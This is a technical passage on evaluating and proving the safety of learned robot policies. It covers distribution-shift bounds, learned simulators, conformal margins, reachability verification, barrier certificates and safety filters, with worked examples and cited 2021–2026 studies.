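A policy that passes 10,000 runs in a warehouse in June may have to work there in December, when the light is dimmer and the floor is wet. A difference between the conditions of testing and use is called distribution shift. The Clopper-Pearson bound, the DKW bound and the $3/n$ rule apply only to the distribution that the evaluator sampled.

A proof about every run has a similar limit, because it covers only the disturbances in its model. For the corridor robot, these are sensor errors of up to 10 cm and motor errors of up to 1 cm when it advances.

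The proof doesn't depend on how often each error occurs. If a worn sensor errs by the full 10 cm a hundred times as often as before, the robot still keeps its 4 cm gap, but a success rate measured before the wear may be badly wrong. However, the proof assumes that the model is accurate, so the guarantee can fail after even a tiny departure from it. If the corridor slopes and the robot creeps forward by 1 mm per step when it should be standing still, it can close the 4 cm gap in 40 steps.

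The proof does at least show what it depends on. If the sensor can be wrong by up to $E$ cm, the same reasoning guarantees a gap of at least $14 - E$ cm after each advance, so the robot tolerates any error below 14 cm. A success rate of 98% measured with one sensor doesn't show whether the rate with a different sensor would be 97% or 10%.

### Adding the size of the shift

The simplest correction for a success rate uses the total variation distance. Let $P$ be the distribution of runs in testing and $Q$ the distribution in use. The distance $t$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event $A$:

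$$t = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

Failure is one such event, so

$$Q(\text{failure}) \le P(\text{failure}) + t.$$

In the CORE-RL test, the upper bound on the best PointGoal policy's failure probability was 3.3%. If the conditions of use differ from the tested ones by at most 5 percentage points, the bound rises to 8.3% with the same confidence, which is above the 5% limit. The failure probability rises by the full 5 points only if the shift turns 5% of all runs from successes into failures.

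Sometimes an evaluator can bound $t$ using other records. Suppose the tests excluded fog, and weather records show that at most 5% of runs will be in fog. If nothing else changes, at least 95% of runs still come from the tested distribution, so $t$ is at most 5 points.

Because the correction adds to the failure probability, even a small shift can greatly weaken a bound on rare failures. A shift of one in a million turns a bound of one in a billion into about one in a million. A better assumption for rare failures is that no kind of run is more than twice as common in use as in testing. The failure probability then at most doubles, however small it was. But this assumption fails if use includes conditions that never occurred in testing, such as the fog.

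An evaluator can also improve on the total variation correction if only the mix of situations changes. Suppose a robot fails in 1% of runs on dry floors and 20% on wet ones, and 10% of the test runs were on wet floors, so its overall failure rate was 2.9%. If 40% of floors are wet in winter, the rate becomes $0.6 \times 1\% + 0.4 \times 20\% = 8.6\%$. The total variation correction would add the 30-point shift in the mix to the original 2.9%, giving an upper bound of 32.9%.

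Reweighting fails if the situations look the same but lead to different outcomes, for example because the cleaners have switched to a more slippery polish. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines both cases for classifiers that may decline to answer. When the share of requests outside a classifier's scope rose to 30%, only 75.3% of its answers were correct. Exact reweighting raised this to 93.5%, but the classifier then answered fewer than half of the requests. When the requests looked the same and only the correct answers changed, reweighting had no information to use.

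### Why the size is seldom known

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) states that nobody can know the size of a shift without prior knowledge. Estimating it from data requires runs in the new conditions, and an evaluator who has those runs can count the failures instead. Counting failures is usually much easier than comparing two distributions over whole runs, each of which may include thousands of camera images.

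Detecting a shift during use is also slow. In *Available Guardrails*, monitoring detected only 11.3% of a 2.5% shift in the correct answers within 2,000 checks.

The distance $t$ can also greatly exaggerate the danger. Moving a camera by a millimetre may change every image slightly, so that no run in use exactly matches any run in testing. Then $t$ is 1, and the corrected guarantee doesn't rule out failure on every run, even if the policy behaves just as before.

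Vincent and colleagues avoid this problem in their 2023 paper by comparing only the costs of the runs. Let $F_{\text{sim}}(x)$ and $F_{\text{real}}(x)$ be the probabilities that the cost is at most $x$ in simulation and in reality. They assume a limit $\alpha$ on the harmful part of the difference:

$$\sup_x \bigl[F_{\text{sim}}(x) - F_{\text{real}}(x)\bigr] \le \alpha.$$

A change that lowers costs doesn't count toward $\alpha$, and $\alpha$ never needs to be larger than $t$. To correct the bound on the probability of failure, the evaluator adds $\alpha$ to it. For the VaR at the 10% level with an $\alpha$ of 5 percentage points, the evaluator bounds the simulated VaR at the 5% level instead. For the mean, the evaluator assigns the highest possible cost to a further share $\alpha$ of runs. In the earlier example of a robot that could miss B by at most 20 m, an $\alpha$ of 5 percentage points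 raises the bound on the mean miss from 4.6 m to 5.6 m.

The paper also shows how much confidence an uncorrected bound loses. The second highest of 50 simulated costs is an upper bound on the VaR at the 10% level with about 97% confidence. After a shift of 5 points, the guaranteed confidence falls to 72%. Using the highest of the 50 costs instead would raise it only to 92%, so an evaluator who wants 95% needs at least 59 runs.

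If a policy fails more often in reality than in simulation, running more simulated tests makes an uncorrected bound on its failure rate less likely to hold for the real robot. Suppose a policy fails in 10% of runs in simulation and 15% in reality. A 95% upper confidence bound from 50 simulated runs holds for the real robot about 75% of the time. With 10,000 simulated runs, the bound is about 10.5% and almost never holds for the real robot.

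Vincent and colleagues tested the corrected failure bounds on a simulated four-legged robot by changing the noise in its starting position. The bounds kept their confidence level whenever the shift stayed within the chosen $\alpha$. But the researchers concede that choosing $\alpha$ may be difficult. For the probability of failure, the choice is close to circular, because $\alpha$ is a limit on how much that probability can rise.

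### A moved camera

A shift that looks minor to a person can be very large for a policy. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained the network π0.5 on simulated tabletop tasks filmed by one fixed camera, then moved the camera.

| Camera | Runs | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual position | 2,000 | 91.1% | about 89.8% to 92.3% |
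| Moved, all changes | 4,797 | 16.8% | 15.8% to 17.9% |
| Different distance | 939 | 1.1% | 0.6% to 1.9% |
| Different position around the scene | 2,976 | 13.2% | 12.0% to 14.5% |
| Different direction | 882 | 45.7% | 42.4% to 49.0% |

The success rate fell by 74 points after someone moved the camera, so $t$ was at least 0.74. An evaluator who had tested only the usual camera position could have certified a success rate of nearly 90% with high confidence, but that rate would no longer have held after the move. More test runs in the usual position would have narrowed the interval around 91% without revealing the problem.

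Huang and colleagues masked the camera on the robot's wrist to isolate the effect of the other camera. A robot that could use both would probably lose less. The 4,797 runs aren't fully independent, because they include three from each of 1,599 set-ups. The interval is therefore probably a little too narrow, but that hardly matters for a gap of this size.

Training can recover much of the lost performance. Huang and colleagues retrained the network on pairs of images that showed the same scene from two cameras, and penalised it for responding differently to them. The new policy succeeded in 87.2% of runs with moved cameras and 94.2% with the usual one. But the training images covered the same range of camera positions as the test. When the researchers left part of that range out of training, the penalty still helped at new distances and at new angles around the table, but it made results worse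 at a greater height. On a real robot, a policy trained with this method succeeded in 79 of 90 runs from camera positions used in training and 67 of 90 from new ones.

### Can a learned simulator stand in for reality?

Evaluators who can't test a robot in new conditions may be able to simulate those conditions. An ordinary simulator requires someone to model the objects and their physics. A newer alternative is a neural network trained on videos to predict what the robot's cameras will show after each action. The policy responds to the predicted images as if they came from the cameras.

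*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye et al., 2026) used such a network to repeat the tests behind a real-world ranking of eight policies. Each simulated run started from the first images of a real one, and another AI model scored the resulting video from 0 to 5 for progress on the task. Over 4,186 runs, the policies' scores correlated at 0.989 with their scores on the real ranking. The whole evaluation took about 100 hours on one graphics processor, so this looks like a low-compute way to choose which policies deserve a real test.

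A correlation doesn't give a success probability. It stays the same if we add a constant to every score or multiply them all by a positive constant. Suppose four policies really succeed in 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of runs, and a simulator gives them 40%, 55%, 70% and 85%. The correlation is exactly 1, but a customer who requires 60% and relies on the simulator would accept the policy that succeeds half the time. RoboWorld's progress scores don't estimate a success rate. When Jeon and colleagues scored each run as a success or failure, the correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.970 to 0.922.

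When the starting images were edited to show places such as a spacecraft and a mine tunnel, the correlation between the simulated and real rankings was still 0.970. But the real tests took place in ordinary surroundings, so this shows only that the simulated ranking changed little. Nobody knows how the policies would rank in a real mine.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested success rates directly in *DreamTrue*. They ran four policies 240 times in an ordinary physics simulator and gave the recorded actions to two learned simulators, their own DreamTrue and an earlier one called Ctrl-World. People then judged from the generated videos whether each run had succeeded.

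| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs that looked successful | 26 of 144 | 12 of 144 |
| Successful runs that looked failed | 13 of 96 | 11 of 96 |
| Average bias in the success rate | +5.4 points | +0.4 points |
| Average size of the error | 12.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Rank correlation | 0.850 | 0.937 |

Ctrl-World overestimated weak policies most. The line that best fits its results gives a score of about 9% to a policy that never succeeds and about 100% to one that always succeeds. Li and colleagues attribute this kind of error to training videos that mostly show successes, so the simulator may show an object rising with the gripper even after the gripper has missed it. DreamTrue's bias is low partly because its errors cancel out. Its success rates for particular tasks and policies were still wrong by 7 percentage points on average. The comparison was also fairly easy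 for both simulators because the actions were fixed in advance. When a policy responds to the generated images, one wrong image can lead to a wrong action and then to further errors.

Calibrated physics simulators can come closer. In *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), each of six policies had an average success rate in simulation within 5 points of its real one. But Wang and colleagues retrained each policy on simulated data first, so the simulated and real robots weren't running the same network.

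A few real runs can turn an imperfect simulator into a source of valid bounds. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) pairs some real runs with simulated runs under the same conditions. If $s$ is a simulated score and $r$ a real one, the basic estimate of real performance is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (r_j - s_j),$$

where $N$ is the large number of simulated runs and $n$ the small number of pairs. If the simulator averages 85% but scores 6 points too high in the pairs, the estimate is 79%. A constant bias does no harm, because the pairs reveal it. Errors that vary from run to run widen the interval. The method saved more than 20 to 25% of the real testing, which is useful but leaves most of the work to be done on hardware.

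### Leaving room for a shift

Another approach is to design for a shift of limited size. Rahaman and colleagues consider a robot that must avoid moving obstacles, and start from conformal prediction. Suppose a program predicts where the obstacles will go, and an engineer has recorded its error in 99 runs. In a new run from the same distribution, the error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 errors, so with probability at least 90% it is no larger than the 90th smallest recorded error. If the robot adds at least that distance to its normal clearance around the predicted positions, it therefore avoids a collision with probability at least 90%.

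If the shift can increase each error by at most $r$, the robot adds $r$ to the distance. A large $r$ would make the robot too cautious to make progress. Rahaman and colleagues therefore train a second network to generate typical errors for the current conditions, which the robot identifies from a measurement such as traffic density. Then $r$ has to cover only the difference between the generated and real errors.

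This guarantee assumes that the measured quantity captures what has changed, that the remaining difference has a known limit, and that the robot can always find a plan that keeps its distance. Rahaman and colleagues estimate the limit using some data from the new conditions or similar ones. With the margin, the robot met its 90% target in ten simulated variants of a two-lane corridor. A robot that relied on the old errors often collided if it planned only once, though replanning prevented many of these collisions. The calculation takes up to half a second per step, which is still too slow for the simulated robot, since it moves every eighth of a second.

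With a sealed policy, the evaluator can at least test a wider range of conditions than the customer expects. For example, the designers of *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026), a method that lets a robot decline to act, aimed for safety violations in at most 5% of cases. The median rate stayed below that under four mild shifts, but rose to 5.4% at a noise level of 0.21, just outside the calibrated range, and to 11.2% at 0.30. They recommend calibrating for noise up to 0.20 if the robot will face noise up to 0.15. The gradual rise is encouraging, but a policy can also fail abruptly, as in the case of the moved camera.

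### When the surroundings respond

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a robot benchmark, distinguishes changes made before a run from changes made during it in response to what the robot has done. If the rule for making changes during a run is fixed and the policy doesn't change, the closed loop has a single distribution of runs, so an evaluator can still count successes. The same is true when pedestrians always react to a robot in the same way.

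If an updated policy makes a car drive faster, pedestrians will behave differently around it, so records collected with the old policy will no longer apply. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls this an endogenous distribution shift. Even if the policy stays the same, pedestrians may also learn over the years that driverless cars always stop for them, and start stepping out more often.

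Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. They used conformal prediction to draw a region around the pedestrian's predicted path that should have contained the real path in 90% of runs. When they calibrated the region only once, it contained the real path in almost none. (Leaving the region doesn't necessarily mean a collision.)

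Their remedy is to change the policy in small steps and collect new runs after each one. Let $q$ be the radius that would have been large enough under the current policy $\pi$, and suppose that changing the policy by some amount moves other people's paths by at most $\beta$ times that amount. The radius for the next policy $\pi'$ must then satisfy

$$r' \ge q + \beta\,\|\pi' - \pi\|.$$

In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others with a starting radius of 8 m. In the first flights, 1.31 m would have been enough for that policy, but a smaller radius would change the drone's route and so how the others behaved. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore reduced the radius only to 3.82 m at first, and reached about 1 m after five updates. No drones collided, but none collided under simpler methods either, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions.

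The method requires a safe policy to start from, fresh runs after every update and a known $\beta$. A value for $\beta$ is hard to justify when people are involved, because a slightly slower car can make a pedestrian cross instead of waiting. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) extends the approach to controllers that correct their course during a run, and it also needs a limit on the effect of each policy change.

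### When someone wants the policy to fail

An attacker can study the policy and choose conditions that make it fail. The faulty corridor policy $\pi'$, which drives forward when the sensor reads exactly 13.37 cm, does well in repeated trials if that reading is rare, but an attacker who can alter the sensor's readings can make it crash every time.

If attackers can reach only a small share of runs, a success rate still means something. When that share is at most 1%, the failure probability rises by at most 1 point, however clever the attack. Otherwise, the guarantee has to cover the worst choice in a set $\mathcal{A}$ of possible attacks:

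$$\sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} P_a(\text{failure}) \le \varepsilon.$$

The set of attacks needs a limit, such as changing each reading by at most 4 cm, because no policy can cope with an attacker who controls everything. With that limit, the proof for the original corridor policy covers every attack if the sensor's natural error is at most 6 cm, since the total error never exceeds 10 cm.

Such statements can require a lot of caution. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues consider it too conservative to plan for everything pedestrians could possibly do, and it makes little sense when people merely want to cross the road. Planning for every possible action is the right standard against an attacker, but testing particular attacks, as in the CORE-RL tests, can't show that a policy meets it. That requires an argument that covers all the attacks in the set at once.

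## Can a learned policy be proved safe from its weights?

The corridor proof depended on what the policy would do for every possible sensor reading, and a neural network's weights contain that information. The faulty policy $\pi'$, for example, advances 5 cm when the reading is exactly 13.37 cm. An evaluator who can only run the policy would find this fault only by happening to test that reading. With the weights, however, the evaluator can compute limits on the output for all readings between 13 and 14 cm at once, and correct limits must include the 5 cm advance.

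### Following a set of states

Reachability analysis uses such limits to follow all possible runs together. It starts with the set $R_0$ of states in which the robot might begin. A program bounds the commands that the network could give in those states, then bounds the states that those commands and the noise could lead to, and repeats this for every step up to the horizon. If the policy $\pi$ reads the state directly, $f$ describes the plant and $W$ is the set of possible disturbances, each step computes

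$$U_t \supseteq \{\pi(s) : s \in R_t\}, \qquad R_{t+1} \supseteq \{f(s,u,w) : s \in R_t,\ u \in U_t,\ w \in W\}.$$

The computed sets may be too large but never too small. If no computed set touches the unsafe set, no run can become unsafe before the horizon. If a computed set lies inside the goal, every run has reached the goal by that time. But if a computed set overlaps the unsafe set, either the policy is unsafe or the computed set is too large, and the program has to find a real failure by simulation to tell which.

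The computed sets tend to grow too large over time. Suppose a robot stands somewhere between −1 and 1 on a line, and its network always moves it halfway to zero. Bounding the network's output gives the correct range of moves, from −0.5 to 0.5. Adding that range to the range of positions gives −1.5 to 1.5, because the calculation leaves out the fact that a robot at 1 always moves left. After ten steps the computed range is about −58 to 58, while the real robot is within 0.001 of zero. VIPARS made a similar simplification by treating position and velocity as independent.

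One remedy is to split the starting range. With 20 pieces of width 0.1, the computed range after one step is −0.55 to 0.55, close to the true −0.5 to 0.5. But the number of pieces, like the number of tests in a grid, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Another is to bound each unit by sloping lines instead of constants, which preserves some of the relation between position and move. With the best slopes, this gives exactly −0.5 to 0.5 here. In larger networks, some error usually remains at every step, and the next step starts from a set that includes it.

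### What verifiers can prove in 2026

An annual competition tests programs of this kind on neural controllers. The 2026 round compared four programs on 12 tasks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The table shows some of the results for three of them.

| Task | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance for 5 s when the car ahead brakes | 6 | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
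| Quadrotor reaches and holds a height within 5 s | 12 | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 58 min | Undecided |
| Robot avoids an obstacle and reaches a goal, ordinary training | 4 | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not proved |
| Same task, training for robustness | 4 | Proved, 2 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 8 s |
| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit for 40 s | 4 | Undecided | No result | Undecided |

These are real proofs about closed loops, but the networks are small. None has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. Verifying a neural network is an NP-complete problem, so probably no method is fast for every network. The verdicts were essentially the same as in 2025, though JuliaReach had become several times faster on some tasks.

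The failures show how quickly the bounds can loosen. Simulated runs of the spacecraft appear stable, but CORA's computed set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues blame the speed limit, which is harder to handle because it depends on the distance to the other craft. To balance a pole on a cart, the network acts 50 times a second for 10 seconds, so errors can accumulate over 500 steps. CORA succeeded on this task only when each of the four starting ranges was cut to 40% of its length, which leaves under 3% of the original region. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only from a starting region a trillion times smaller than the required one.

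The way a network is trained strongly affects how long it takes to prove it safe. CORA completed the proof for the obstacle task about 180 times faster for the network trained on whole sets of states than for the one trained on single states. A developer who wants a proof should therefore plan for it during training.

The programs also found policies that fail. CORA disproved 7 of its 23 test cases, including a controller for a simplified aeroplane, and left 2 undecided. A disproof is more useful than a low success rate because it comes with a specific run that engineers can study.

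The proofs depend on details of the control loop that seem minor. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that a pendulum controller works when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth program, immrax, can only model a controller that updates continuously, and the same network fails under that assumption.

### A bound of 1%

If the noise is unbounded, the robot could be anywhere after one step, so reachability analysis can't exclude any state. A certificate can still give a probability. Suppose a robot moves along a line according to

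$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \pi(x_t) + w_t,$$

where the noise $w_t$ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, whatever has happened before. The robot starts at zero and is safe between −1 and 1. A verifier has shown from the weights that, before noise, the policy at least halves the robot's distance from zero:

$$|x + \pi(x)| \le \tfrac{1}{2}|x| \quad \text{for every } x \text{ from } -1 \text{ to } 1.$$

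The noise adds its variance, 0.0001, to the expected square of the position. Therefore

$$E[x_{t+1}^2 \mid x_t] \le \tfrac{1}{4}x_t^2 + 0.0001 \le x_t^2 + 0.0001.$$

Suppose the robot freezes as soon as it leaves the interval. Its squared position starts at zero and rises on average by at most 0.0001 per step, so after 100 steps its expected value is at most 0.01. Every run that has left the interval has a squared position of at least 1. If more than 1% of runs had left, the expected squared position would be above 0.01, so the probability of leaving within 100 steps is at most 1%.

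The squared position is an example of a barrier certificate. In general, let $B$ be a function that is never negative, is at most $a$ at the start and at least $b$ in every unsafe state, and rises on average by at most $c$ per step. Then

$$P(\text{unsafe within } T \text{ steps}) \le \frac{a + cT}{b}.$$

*Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Polynomial Time-Delayed Systems* (2026) traces results of this kind to work by Kushner in 1967 and by Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas in 2004. The 1% doesn't come with a confidence level because the calculation uses no simulated runs, but the calculation requires a correct model of the plant and the noise.

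Checking the halving condition across the whole interval requires the weights, because running the policy tests it at only one position at a time. A verifier that has the weights can divide the interval into small pieces and bound the network's output on each.

A real network would probably not satisfy the condition, because its output at zero would have to be exactly zero. The condition can be loosened slightly. Suppose the verifier can show only that, before noise, the robot ends up within half its previous distance from zero or within 0.005 of zero, whichever is larger. The expected square then rises by at most 0.000125 per step, and the bound becomes 1.25%.

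The 1% bound is very cautious, partly because the same calculation would work for any policy that never moved the robot away from zero. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a different function uses the halving to give a much tighter bound. The function $e^{3750x^2}$ starts at 1, its expected value at most doubles at each step, and its actual value must reach $e^{3750}$ for the robot to leave. The probability of leaving within 100 steps is therefore at most $2^{100}/e^{3750}$, which is below $10^{-1500}$. This is not a realistic forecast, because a broken motor is far more likely, but it shows how much the bound depends on the choice of function.

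The squared position gives an upper bound on the probability of failure that grows with the number of steps and reaches 100% after 10,000. No function could give a permanent safety guarantee under unbounded noise, so *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines safety over a fixed number of steps.

### Training a second network as the certificate

The square of the position was an easy guess. For more complicated systems, researchers train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, did this for the requirement to reach a goal while avoiding danger. Their certificate, a "reach-avoid supermartingale", assigns each state a value $V$ that is never negative. To prove a success probability of at least $p$, it must meet three further conditions:

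- $V$ is at most 1 in every starting state.
- $V$ is at least $1/(1-p)$ in every unsafe state.
- Until the robot reaches the goal, $V$ falls on average by at least some fixed amount $\varepsilon > 0$ at every step from a state where it is at most $1/(1-p)$.

For $p = 0.9$, $V$ has to rise from 1 to 10 before the robot can be in danger. By Ville's inequality, this happens in at most one run in ten. In the other runs, $V$ can't fall forever without becoming negative, so the robot must reach the goal. A single function therefore replaces both the invariant and the decreasing quantity in the corridor proofs, and the guarantee holds without a deadline.

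The policy and the certificate are trained in a loop. After each round, a verifier checks the conditions on a grid of states. It uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the values can change, to cover the states between grid points. Any state where a condition fails goes into the training data for the next round.

Žikelić and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks, using two hidden layers of 128 units in both networks. They proved success probabilities of at least 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for a robot that had to avoid two obstacles.

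They also tried to certify policies that had received only a fifth as much initial training. With the policy held fixed, they found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When the loop could also change the policy, it succeeded on two, with probabilities of 96.7% and 80.9%. So the method seems better for producing certifiable policies than for checking finished ones. A customer who used it to check a finished policy could easily get no certificate, which wouldn't show that the policy was bad.

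High probabilities are hard to prove because the certificate has to be very steep. For $p = 99.9999\%$, its value has to rise from 1 in the starting states to a million in the unsafe ones, so the verifier needs an extremely fine grid. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train the network to output the logarithm of the value instead, which has to rise only from 0 to about 13.8. In one of their examples, with $p = 99.99\%$, this allows a grid more than 60 times as coarse in each dimension. Using the logarithm and better estimates of the Lipschitz constants, they proved probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

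The number of dimensions still seriously limits what can be proved. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) builds the proof into the training. Its loss function measures the worst possible violation in every cell of the state space, so a loss of zero means the certificate is valid everywhere. On a standard test system, proving a 95% success probability took 14 seconds in two dimensions, 11 minutes in three, 71 minutes in four and 32 hours in five.

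Their most realistic example is a simulated XV-15, a NASA aircraft with tilting rotors, which had to go from near-hover to forward flight in turbulence. Training the controller and certificate together took about 23 hours, although the model had only three dimensions. The controller was proved to succeed with a probability of at least 95%, and it succeeded in every simulated flight.

Reinforcement learning may already supply part of a certificate, because many of its algorithms estimate a value function, the total future reward expected from each state, with later rewards counting for less. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) shows that a suitable reward turns this function into a certificate. Suppose a robot earns 1 at every step once it reaches B, where it stays, and each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%. The value is 10 at B, 9 one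 step away and 8.1 two steps away. Subtracting these values from 10 gives 0, 1 and 1.9, so the result decreases as the robot approaches B.

The theorem covers any requirement in linear temporal logic that the policy satisfies with probability 1, including "keep visiting B forever". It requires a limit on the expected time to reach the rewarded states, because the fall per step gets smaller with distance. So far, Abate and colleagues have tested it only on small grid worlds, where they calculated the value function exactly. A value function estimated by a neural network would contain errors, so a verifier would still have to check it.

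### Certificates fitted to samples

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) stresses that a learned certificate guarantees nothing until someone verifies it. When a full check is too slow, researchers can check the conditions at random states instead. Kong and colleagues did this for a ten-dimensional system in 94 seconds, using a million states. If the final fitting step adjusts $d$ numbers, the theory requires

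$$N \ge \frac{2\,(\ln(1/\delta) + d)}{\varepsilon}$$

samples. With confidence $1-\delta$, the conditions then hold everywhere except in a share $\varepsilon$ of the state space. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, which explains the speed.

In the ten-dimensional example, the confidence was $1 - 10^{-9}$ and the share was 0.013%. As with Wu and colleagues' one-step certificates, this is a share of the states, not of the robot's time. Neither number is the probability that the robot fails.

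Suppose that, for the robot on the line, the halving condition holds on 99.99% of the interval and fails only on a tiny piece around zero, where the network sends the robot straight to 2. The robot starts at zero, so it leaves the interval in every run. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their success probability follows only if the conditions also hold in the unchecked remainder. A known limit on how sharply the policy can change would rule out this example.

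Researchers can also sample whole runs. In *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025), $\varepsilon$ bounds the probability that a new run violates the certificate's conditions, so states that the robot visits often count for more. This bound is much closer to what a user wants to know. But for a fixed policy with a deadline, an evaluator can apply Clopper-Pearson to the same runs to bound the probability of failure without fitting a certificate.

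Researchers need further assumptions to get a bound on the safety probability that covers the gaps between samples. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) obtains such a bound, with a chosen confidence, for a system with unknown equations. Kong and colleagues note that the number of samples required by this method grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Samari and colleagues describe an alternative that uses structural properties of the system.

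### Proofs about camera images

In all the proofs so far, the policy received the state itself, such as a position and a speed. A policy with a camera receives an image, and no simple equation gives the image for each state. A verifier could allow every possible image as input, but most combinations of pixels look like static, and some of those would probably make the policy fail.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), by Katz and colleagues, offers a solution for an aircraft that must stay on the runway while taxiing. The aircraft's state has two variables, its distance from the centre line and its heading error. Katz and colleagues trained an image generator on pictures from a flight simulator. The generator produces an image from the state and two extra numbers, which account for differences between images taken in the same state. Joining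 the generator to the policy gives a network with only four inputs, which a verifier can handle much like one that receives the state directly.

To make this tractable, they had to reduce colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16 and replace the generator with a smaller network that imitates it, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024).

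Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, 2026) went further with a car that must brake before it hits a stationary obstacle. The car starts up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s, and its camera images are 32 by 32 pixels. They divided the starting states into 10,000 cells, 38% of which an earlier method had left undecided.

| Image model | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | Computing time |
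|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 GPU-hours |
| Grey, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 GPU-hours |
| Colour, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 GPU-hours so far |

The unsafe cells don't necessarily indicate a flaw in the policy. Under the paper's equations, the car can decelerate at no more than 7.93 m/s², so in about 31% of the starting states it would hit the obstacle even under full braking.

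The new method gained most from working backwards. It computes which states could lead to a crash and shows that they don't overlap with the states the car could be in, so it doesn't have to follow the car's possible states all the way to the horizon, where the bounds are loosest. It proved 3,774 cells safe this way.

The complete result for grey images is less impressive than it looks, because the grey-image generator reproduces the average brightness of a scene but loses its structure. The colour model is more faithful, and its extra inputs represent physical conditions, so it is clear which conditions a proof covers. But Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested that model on simulated images, and they state that no formal guarantee connects it to a real camera. The proof does not apply to a real scene with glare that the model never produces.

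A more accurate network can also be harder to prove safe. The colour results are for a car whose image-reading network has 98,000 parameters. A network with 1.73 million parameters estimated distances more than twice as accurately, but in 10 GPU-hours the method could prove only 10 cells safe with it, compared with 120 for the smaller one. OpenVLA, the robot-arm network that put a juice carton in the basket, is far larger than either, with about seven billion parameters.

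### Could such proofs cover AI systems in general?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this kind of guarantee to AI systems generally. It requires a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification according to the model. The robot on the line is a small example. Its world model is the equation for the next position, its specification is to stay between −1 and 1 for 100 steps, and its verifier checks the halving condition and calculates the 1%.

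Sceptics object that an adequate world model is out of reach for most of what AI systems do. The braking proof needed a model of only one car, one stationary obstacle and some small images, and even that model isn't linked to a real camera. A chatbot that gives medical advice affects people through what they believe and decide, and nobody has equations for that. Better theorem provers could reduce the 1,043 GPU-hours, but they couldn't establish whether the model was accurate.

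Dalrymple and colleagues answer part of this objection. They argue that a world model doesn't have to be complete, and that the detail it needs depends on the specification and the use. It can also overestimate what might happen, as the corridor proof did with sensor errors.

This works well when the overestimate is small enough that a safe policy still exists. A car that must allow for everything pedestrians could physically do can hardly move, but a proof that assumes they behave as usual doesn't cover a pedestrian who runs into the road. For many tasks that involve people, there may be no model that includes all the ways they actually behave and still permits a proof.

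Another answer is to learn the model from data and measure its error, as *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) recommends. A known error is easy to include in the bound. If the model's distribution over the next position of the robot on the line is always within 0.0001 of the true one in total variation distance, the error over 100 steps is at most 1 percentage point, so the bound rises from 1% to 2%. But the 0.0001 limit has to hold in every state the robot might enter, including rare ones with little data.

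Average accuracy doesn't provide such a limit. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety, because errors at any stage can lead to unsafe decisions. Training can make this problem worse, because developers who keep adjusting a policy until a proof succeeds may end up with one that passes only because of a mistake in the model.

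The objection is therefore strong against guarantees for general-purpose AI systems, at least for now, but much weaker against guarantees for machines with well-understood physics and a narrow task. The policy for such a machine may still be too large to verify, in which case engineers can try to prove something about a smaller component that checks the policy's actions while the machine runs.

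## Can safety be enforced without knowing how the policy works?

Engineers call such a component a safety filter. The policy proposes an action, and the filter checks whether the robot could still stay safe after taking it. If so, the filter passes the action to the motors; otherwise, it substitutes a different one. Engineers need to prove properties of only the filter and the plant, so the policy can be as large as OpenVLA and run on a computer they can't inspect.

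### Braking in time

Suppose a robot drives at 2 m/s towards a stationary box and can brake at 4 m/s². To stop, it needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{2^2}{2 \times 4} = 0.5 \text{ m}.$$

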